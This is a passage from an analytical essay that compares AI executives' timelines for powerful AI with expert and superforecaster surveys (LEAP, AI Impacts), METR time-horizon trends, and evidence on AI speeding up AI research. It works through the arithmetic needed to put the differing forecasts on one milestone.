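Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid scenario matches only some of the executives' claims. The scenario includes robots that do plumbing, which powerful AI doesn't require, so the panel's figure for powerful AI alone would probably be higher. But the panel was considering the end of 2030, two and a half years after Amodei's window closes, and its figure for mid-2028 would be lower. The scenario also only has to be the closest of the three, so a world with brilliant software and clumsy robots might count as "rapid" even though it doesn't fit the description.

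Taken at face value, the panel's 23% by the end of 2030 is at least 27 points below the probability Amodei seems to give for mid-2028. Hassabis could be much closer to the panel, since someone who says "five to ten years" in August 2025 may well give less than an even chance by the end of 2030. This comparison suggests that a large gap remains with Amodei and Musk, and possibly a modest one with Hassabis.

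### A share of votes

Unfortunately, the 23% can't be taken at face value, because it is a predicted share of the panel's votes, which the Institute first reported as a probability. titotal uses a worked example to show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it by mistake if it isn't. Her chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then:

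0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The same sum gives her best estimate of the share of votes, if 90% and 20% are the shares she expects in the two cases. Working backwards from an answer shows that the same figure could represent very different expectations about AI. A forecaster who expects those shares and *answers* 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. But if she expects the panel to be slow to recognise rapid progress, with 60% choosing it when it happens and 5% when it doesn't, an answer of 23% implies that she gives it about a 33% chance.

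Most panelists probably didn't do any such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, has said that he misread it. If most of the others wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was, the first published version happened to be accurate.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design on the grounds that the Institute wants to score its forecasters, and a vote provides an official answer that a question about what the world is "really" like in 2030 would lack. He gave the example of a panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob how his peers will vote at least separates his own view from the group's, and the Institute can reward him for accuracy. titotal replies that one question can't do this, because a person who expects a clear verdict but thinks the chances are even and a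 person who thinks the panel votes at random could both answer 50%.

By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the wording in both the report and the announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and that the error does not greatly affect them. That is fair for the report as a whole, but the error matters more for a comparison with executives, because the affected question came closest to their claims.

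### How slow is the slow scenario?

Before becoming the first to notice the voting problem, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario describes something "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Panelists had no option for a world in which AI stalls. Bouchard suspects that this made fast progress look normal and raised the answers for all the faster outcomes. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, and noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

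One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, so a panelist who expects stagnation can choose "slow". He added that some respondents had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He agreed that the report should include the "best matching" condition whenever it gives the results.

Events have favoured those respondents on software. Using the same pairing of success rates as before, the Mythos preview could probably complete half of METR's 16-hour tasks in May 2026. Those tasks are twice as long as the slow scenario requires, though freelance jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks. The robots remain an obstacle, which explains why one informed person could call the paragraph out of date while another called it wildly ambitious.

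The objection about framing still applies. If a list of options that starts high leads people to give higher answers, the panel's 23% is too large, and the true gap with Amodei and Musk is wider than it appears. Bouchard notes that only a second version of the question could measure the effect. AI Impacts found its much larger wording effects that way, and the Institute has said it is including framing tests in LEAP.

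### The same scenarios, put to economists

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios but asked for something closer to a probability. Participants divided 100% among the scenarios according to which one they expected a panel of experts to judge the best match. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

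These figures are five to ten points lower than the 23% from LEAP's experts. The passage of time doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when LEAP asked its own panel about the scenarios again in February 2026, the median expert answered 20%, the same as in the first wave. Asking for a probability instead of a share of votes may have lowered the answers, as titotal's example would predict. But the two studies also recruited different people, and more than half of the experts in the second were economists.

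Using 14% or 23% makes little difference to the gap with Amodei and Musk. Both groups put the chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030 well below 50%, even though their question gave AI more time than Amodei does.

### White-collar jobs

Employment forecasts can be compared without defining AGI. Experts in the LEAP survey forecast how the number of Americans working in six white-collar occupations would change between January 2025 and December 2030. The occupations were software developers, lawyers, financial managers, human resources specialists, public relations specialists and architects, which together had about 4.5 million jobs in May 2024. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected growth of 2%; the recent trend would give 6.8%. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more.

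The shortfall from the trend is 4.8 points, or about 220,000 jobs. Musk agreed with a post saying all jobs would be gone by 2030. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Either outcome would mean far greater job losses than the panel forecasts.

This disagreement is a poor guide to the remaining gap in dates, even though it looks like the clearest of all. Murphy and colleagues didn't ask how much of the change AI would cause, so the 2% also reflects whatever panelists expected from recessions and interest rates. More than a third of the jobs belong to software developers, who may not be typical. Murphy and colleagues also treat Amodei's "could" as a prediction when they compare it with the panel's median, but that median is compatible with a warning about what could happen.

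An employment forecast depends on what employers do with AI as well as on what AI can do. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking for economic forecasts that assumed the rapid scenario would come true. Even then, economists expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% today. The labour force includes people who are looking for work, so this forecast doesn't rule out unemployment on the scale Amodei describes, but it is far from a forecast that machines will take every job.

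Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. An economist could therefore accept an executive's date for the technology and still reject most of the executive's claims about jobs.

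## Measurable milestones on which several groups have given dates

Turning "powerful AI" into a testable statement requires guessing what Amodei meant by it. Narrower milestones, such as whether an AI system can write an acceptable research paper, require less guesswork. Researchers, forecasters and people at AI companies have given dates for such milestones in AI research, software, mathematics and programming. Most of these milestones are only a few years away, so the gaps between their dates should be smaller in years even if the groups disagree just as much about the pace of progress.

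### The automation of AI research

AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement, which makes this an important milestone for optimists and sceptics alike.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Fine-tune an existing language model, given one sentence of instruction | at least 50% by 2028 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Replicate a published machine-learning study | 50% by 2035 |
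| AI researchers | October 2023 | Carry out a new study and write a conference-quality paper | 50% by 2042 |
| OpenAI | late 2025 | An automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI that fully trains its successor | over 60% by the end of 2028 |

The researchers' answers come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked about the whole occupation of AI researcher and about the three tasks in the table, which are parts of that job. In the hardest task, an AI is given a one-sentence research question and, with no further help, conducts the study and writes a paper that a leading conference could accept. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

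Clark's milestone is broader. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 people will more likely than not be able to tell an AI system, "Make a better version of yourself", and leave it to work alone. The system would have to think of improvements, test them and train the new model, but it wouldn't have to be cheaper than human researchers. Clark spoke as Anthropic launched a research agenda on this subject, which Axios calls partly a "positioning play".

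OpenAI's date is harder to compare because it is a target with no stated probability. A company can set a target it has only a modest chance of meeting.

Clark's date can still be compared with the researchers', because a system that could build a better successor by itself could almost certainly carry out one machine-learning study and write it up. The researchers were therefore dating the easier milestone, yet their date of 2042 is at least 13 years after Clark's. They answered two and a half years before he did, which explains some of the difference. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by a quarter. If their expected wait for the research paper fell by the same proportion, they would have said about 2039 in the 2024 round, still ten years after Clark's date.

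Opinion on this milestone seems to depend partly on where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. LEAP found few such differences between professions, but its questions were about matters such as taxis and drug sales.

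Researchers' dates were much closer to Clark's in the Cybernews poll of October 2026. Playtech reports that 26.2% of the 103 respondents thought AI could already improve itself and another 21.4% expected this within two years, so the typical respondent's date was close to Clark's. However, the poll asked about a system that *contributes* to building a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement. Some respondents may have thought that today's coding assistants already qualify.

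### How far the automation has gone

In November and December 2025, LEAP ran a survey on AI research and development that used hard programming problems as one indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

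This error is smaller than it sounds, because there were only 15 problems. According to a note under the Institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no model had solved before.

Panelists in the same wave also forecast when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The experts' median was 2032, the superforecasters' 2033 and the public's 2031. Sam Altman has discussed a similar milestone with the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that companies worth a billion dollars and run by two or three people were about two and a half years away. Altman thought AI could do it sooner. But three companies worth $10 billion each are a much harder milestone than one worth a billion, so the different definitions could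 explain most of the difference in dates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to triple the pace of AI progress in the next few years, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When forecasters assumed that AI already outperformed researchers on month-long projects, the figure was 18%.

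METR, an outside group, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project published an update the same month, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under a title ending "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

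The METR result favours the executives' dates, but outsiders can't check it fully because the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Doubling the speed of research is also much less than doing it without people.

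In an earlier experiment, METR found that AI contributed little to one real research problem, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates, very uncertainly, that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. People had already made the training more than twenty times faster, so the easy improvements were probably gone. Newer models may also do better.

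### The length of software tasks

METR's time horizons give forecasters a more precise milestone. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. METR measures how long each one takes skilled people. An AI system then attempts the task several times, and a program scores the results, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

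p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p(t) is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the system's 50% horizon (the value of t at which that chance is 50%), and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, not to how long the system works alone, and the system may finish them much faster.

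In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when an AI would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Panelists also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, starting from the 1.5 hours that was the record when the survey opened on 20 April. Together, the two answers imply a doubling time for each group before and after the end of 2026:

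| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours by | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | over 7 years |

These calculations use the middle of each year named and treat the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. Even so, it is odd that all three groups expected horizons to keep growing at roughly their long-run pace for eight months and then slow sharply. Some panelists may expect a slowdown because of limits on computing power or data. Others may have extended the trend carefully for the near date but simply chosen a plausible year for the distant one.

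On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added the Mythos preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that experts had expected by the end of December had therefore already happened.

### Extending the trend

To reach eight hours from 3 hours and 6 minutes, the horizon has to double log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 times. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of AI agents and robots, gives METR's doubling times as about four months since 2023 and about seven months since 2019. At four months per doubling, the wait is about five and a half months. The same calculation gives dates for a working week (40 hours) and a working month (167 hours):

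| Task length, 80% success | Doublings needed from May 2026 | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 40 hours | 3.7 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 167 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |

These dates are extrapolations from a trend, not any executive's forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, does a similar calculation and also calls its dates an extrapolation. Anthropic has said that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. On the four-month trend, the 80% horizon reaches two working weeks at about the end of November 2027. Anthropic's statement is therefore close to what anyone would get by extending METR's trend line, and is not independent evidence for early dates.

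The experts' date of 2030 is more than three years later than the four-month trend implies. It also looks late on the seven-month trend, which reaches eight hours in September 2027 if it starts from the 1.5 hours that panelists were given. Superforecasters were closer than experts to both trends.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used in May. To measure a system's limit, METR needs some tasks that the system can't do, and the best systems have begun to solve the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference equivalent to 15 months of progress on the four-month trend.

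METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

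These results support early dates for the eight-hour milestone, since METR's software tasks are the kind that a program can check. They give less support to Clark's forecast, because an AI that builds its own successor has to decide which ideas are worth trying. Developers find it hard to train models for that kind of work, where success is slow or difficult to confirm.

Progress on real work may also be slower than on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because grading has to be automatic. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, since Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, whereas the doubling of progress that METR found was at Anthropic. The two companies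 may differ, or AI may be speeding up research without yet being able to complete long projects alone.

### Mathematics and code

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In LEAP's first waves, the median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The best score was 24% in December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. At that pace of about 17 points a year, it would reach 75% around the end of 2027, three years before the experts' date. Scores have risen faster than that in 2026, so the experts' forecast was too slow by an even wider margin.

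LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of LEAP's first report.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this kind by 2050, at least ten years later than LEAP's experts did. AI Impacts allowed a wider choice of problems but required the AI to work without human help, while LEAP also counts substantial assistance by AI. Both forecasts could therefore be right if mathematicians and AI solve a problem together in the 2030s. A company's announcement of a proof shouldn't settle either forecast until mathematicians have checked it, and even then people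 could disagree about whether AI "substantially" assisted.

AI Digest's respondents, who expected HLMI by 2030, made forecasts for the end of 2025 that are easier to grade. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
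| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Their forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too cautious about Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. So this group, whose dates for HLMI were close to the executives', was not generally too optimistic about the following year.

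Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months did worse, at least in Greenblatt's judgement that November. The outcome depends on whose code is counted, since Anthropic adopted AI coding much sooner than most employers did. The share of code written by AI also depends on how people choose to work, not just on what AI can do. By November eight months had passed, so the wait was already at least a third longer than Amodei's upper limit. A miss of a few months is small beside the gaps in AGI dates, but large for a forecast of three to six months.

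### Years apart and ratios of waiting times

A gap of three years means something different for a milestone expected next year than for one expected in 2050. Dividing the longer wait by the shorter one allows for this:

| Milestone | Earlier date and wait | Later date and wait | Years apart | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, by each speaker's own definition | Amodei: mid-2028, 2 years | LEAP's experts: 2050, 24 years | 22 | 12 |
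| AI research | Clark: end of 2028, 2.6 years | AI researchers, for a research paper: 2042, 19 years | 13 | 7 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Four-month trend: early 2027, 0.8 years | LEAP's experts: 2030, 4.2 years | 3.4 | 5 |

Each wait is measured from the date the person or group answered. The trend in the last row starts from the 1.5 hours that LEAP gave its panelists. If it starts from the Mythos result instead, the dates are 3.7 years apart and the ratio is about nine.

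If one group expects every milestone to take k times as long as a more optimistic group does, and the optimistic group expects to wait w years, their dates differ by (k − 1) × w years. If the AGI ratio of 12 also applied to software tasks, where the wait is 0.8 years, the gap would fall from 22 years to 11 × 0.8, or about nine. The actual gap in the last row is 3.4 years, so the groups also disagree proportionally less about software tasks than about AGI. Still, most of the narrowing comes from the shorter wait, and nearly all of it does if the calculation starts from Mythos.

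The ratios have their own weaknesses. They rise as the earlier date approaches, even if nobody changes their forecast. In mid-2027, Amodei's date would be one year away and the LEAP experts' date 23 years away, so the ratio would be 23 instead of 12. The last row also uses a trend in place of an executive's forecast, and an executive might expect faster or slower progress.

The AI research row is the best evidence that a narrower milestone doesn't remove the disagreement. The researchers in that row were dating an easier achievement than Clark was, yet they expected it to take about seven times as long. But they answered in 2023, and LEAP's experts have since underestimated the speed of progress on FrontierMath, hard programming problems and the length of software tasks. Those errors suggest that researchers would give earlier dates if asked again today. The errors don't show that Clark is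 right, because none of these benchmarks tests whether an AI can choose a good research direction on its own.

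## Converting all the dates to one milestone

Progress on software tasks can be used to predict a date for AGI only if we know how long the remaining steps will take. Someone who expects AI to take over programming in 2028 could expect it to take over every other desk job in 2029 or in 2050. Converting dates to a single milestone therefore requires estimating the time between milestones, which forecasters also disagree about.

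### The steps from automated coder to top expert

The AI Futures Project divides the path into three milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** the company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
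- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

Each milestone should bring the next one closer. Automated coders can build and run experiments quickly, but people are still better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill forecasters call "research taste". Once AI is better at that too, it can do the research needed to master other fields.

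In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The project's August update made the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, about half a year after his April median of mid-2028 for an automated coder.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. On their forecasts, AI will probably automate all white-collar work within months of automating AI research.

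They estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
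| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | during 2027 |
| The project's full model, using only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates are all within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent. Much of the data comes from METR's report on Anthropic and the company's own figures, so an error in either would affect several methods at once. The February date also moves later when the authors require the model to match a slower speed-up in May 2026. Less than three months before the update, the model's probability of a speed-up as large as the current one was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's optimistic settings. The authors have several hypotheses about what went wrong but no firm conclusion.

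Mowshowitz agrees that TED-AI would quickly follow SAR, but he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people giving such warnings as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### Where powerful AI fits in

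Greenblatt connected Anthropic's claim to this sequence by placing powerful AI halfway between a superhuman AI researcher and a "superhuman remote worker", a later milestone in the *AI 2027* scenario. Greenblatt notes that this halfway point comes six months after a superhuman coder in that scenario.

He thinks the real interval could be much longer, perhaps one to four years from full automation of engineering at AI companies to powerful AI. The interval would be short only if automated engineering quickly led to automated research, and automated research then produced systems that can do almost anything. Either step could take longer than expected.

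Kokotajlo's April date for an automated coder is mid-2028. Adding the spacing in *AI 2027* to that date puts powerful AI at about the end of 2028, while adding Greenblatt's range puts it between mid-2029 and mid-2032. Even the later range may be too early, because an automated coder is an easier milestone than full automation. A company might prefer AI to its engineers and still need the engineers for the hardest tenth of the work.

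Greenblatt's other forecasts imply an interval near the low end of his range. If progress up to June 2026 had kept pace with the schedule he derived from Anthropic's prediction, his median would have been around mid-2029 for fully automated AI research and the start of 2031 for powerful AI. The interval between those dates is about 18 months, but it starts from automated research, which comes after automated engineering.

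Even people who use the same sequence of milestones expect different gaps between them. One forecaster, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave an earlier date than Lifland did for an automated coder but a later one for TED-AI.

### Why no single correction fits everyone

A simple formula shows how far apart two reasonable conversions can be. Suppose two milestones are T years apart at today's pace. AI then speeds up most of the work by a factor of s, but a share b takes as long as before, perhaps because it depends on building data centres or waiting for experiments to finish. The wait becomes:

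wait = T × [b + (1 − b) / s]

As an illustration, suppose T = 30 and s = 50. If only 2% of the work cannot be sped up, the wait is 30 × (0.02 + 0.98/50), or about 14 months. If 60% cannot be sped up, it is 30 × (0.6 + 0.4/50), or about 18 years. Two people could therefore agree about today's pace and about how good AI will be at research, yet their dates could need corrections that differ by 17 years.

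LEAP's experts appear to expect a long wait between AI that can do eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The dates they gave the Forecasting Research Institute for the two are 20 years apart, and the superforecasters' are 19. Eight-hour tasks are easier than taking over a company's programming, which accounts for some of the gap, but panelists who expected AI to speed up its own development soon afterwards would presumably have named a much earlier year for AGI.

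Applying one group's interval between eight-hour software tasks and AGI to another group's dates gives absurd results. If AGI followed eight-hour tasks by a few months, the experts' date for AGI would be about 2031, which they clearly don't believe. Subtracting twenty years from Amodei's date for powerful AI would put eight-hour tasks in 2008.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Which interval is right depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research and what limits the effect. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before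 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up from AI of roughly 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Lifland and colleagues use this figure.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are right, a twelvefold gain in productivity has produced less than a twofold gain in progress, which suggests a bottleneck. With s = 12 and an overall speed-up of 1.7, the formula above gives a b of about 0.55. Progress could then be at most about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as fast as without AI, and Anthropic would already be close to that limit.

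That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 12, which comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. If the true gain is threefold, b is about 0.38 and the limit is 2.6. The share b may also fall as AI improves, because a system with better research taste would need fewer experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle the matter, because METR found several plausible interpretations for much of it. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

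Another way to estimate the interval is to compare the tasks AI does best with ordinary work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. By these estimates, the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on everyday work at AI companies.

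A factor of 60 is about six doublings. If horizons double every four months, horizons on everyday work reach the same length two years later, or about three and a half years later if the doubling time is seven months. This evidence therefore supports an interval of years, provided that horizons on everyday work grow as fast as horizons on the other tasks.

Naam disputes that last condition. He reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI's performance on real work falls further behind the forecasts every month. When Greenblatt wrote, he saw no rapid growth in the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones. If Naam is right, AI could reach the ceiling on coding benchmarks many years before it can do most desk jobs.

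### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

In 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published their pilot study on a tripling of the pace of AI progress. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely the tripling was before 2029.

The question measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times the old model's.

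METR also asked participants for forecasts that assumed AI would beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The difference between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about what would follow. Assuming that AI would beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecast, partly because many participants already expected that by 2027.

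Even with that assumption, both groups gave a threefold acceleration only about a one-in-five chance. This may reflect the short timeframe rather than an expectation of strong bottlenecks. The last two-year period that could count began in January 2027, which left little time for AI to get good at research and then triple the pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is still below three, and it measures benchmark scores at one company.

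The participants disagreed much more about what a threefold acceleration would mean. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The median probability for each of four extreme events was over 18% among the experts and under 0.5% among the superforecasters. One such event was world energy use doubling within a year. That gap did not close when participants assumed a threefold acceleration.

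The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### One conversion worked in full

Since the interval depends so much on the forecaster, the safest conversion uses a milestone close to those both sides have already dated. LEAP's performance standard works without its conditions about sale and cost. *Expert-level cognitive work* then means that an AI system, whether in a laboratory or on the market, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

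Neither LEAP's experts nor Amodei has forecast this exact milestone, so the following comparison relies on arithmetic. The "strict" assumptions include only the corrections that the evidence requires. The "generous" assumptions also include uncertain corrections, each about as large as seems plausible, to shrink the gap.

| Step | Effect on the gap | Strict (years) | Generous (years) | Main uncertainty |
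|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with LEAP's 2050 and Amodei's mid-2028 | none | 22 | 22 | whether Amodei's date is a median |
| Stop assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 | wider | +7 | +7 | the chance that it never arrives or arrives later |
| Count systems that are not yet on sale | narrower | 0 | −2 | how long companies hold systems back |
| Remove the cost limit | narrower | 0 | −2 | no survey has measured this |
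| Remove the vote by LEAP's panel | narrower | 0 | −3 | whether panelists allowed for slow recognition |
| Adjust for the date of each forecast | narrower | 0 | −1 | how experts reacted to new results |
| Extend powerful AI to every desk occupation | narrower | 0 | −4 | how long the last occupations take |
| **Remaining gap** | | **29** | **17** | |

**Accounting for the chance of no AGI this century** is the largest correction, and it widens the gap. LEAP's experts gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, which moves their overall median from 2050 to about 2057. With the same straight-line interpolation, a 90% chance would put the median at 2053, and a 70% chance at 2063.

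**From laboratory to product.** According to The Indian Express, three of the internal models that METR studied finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them by early November. The oldest had therefore waited at least three months, which rounds to zero in the table. A company might hold back a more dangerous system for much longer, so the generous column allows two years.

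If the first system to meet the performance standard costs 50 times as much as human labour, its cost must fall tenfold to meet LEAP's limit of five times. That takes one year if costs fall tenfold a year and about two years if they fall threefold a year. Both rates are assumptions. The cost correction may be close to zero for powerful AI, because Amodei's description requires enough computing power to run millions of copies.

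When the milestone is a panel vote, some experts may have named a later year because they expected their colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI. Three years is a generous allowance for that delay.

The two forecasts were made only weeks apart. Most panelists probably answered before METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos preview, which came about half a year earlier than the experts' forecasts implied. A one-year correction more than accounts for that half-year difference.

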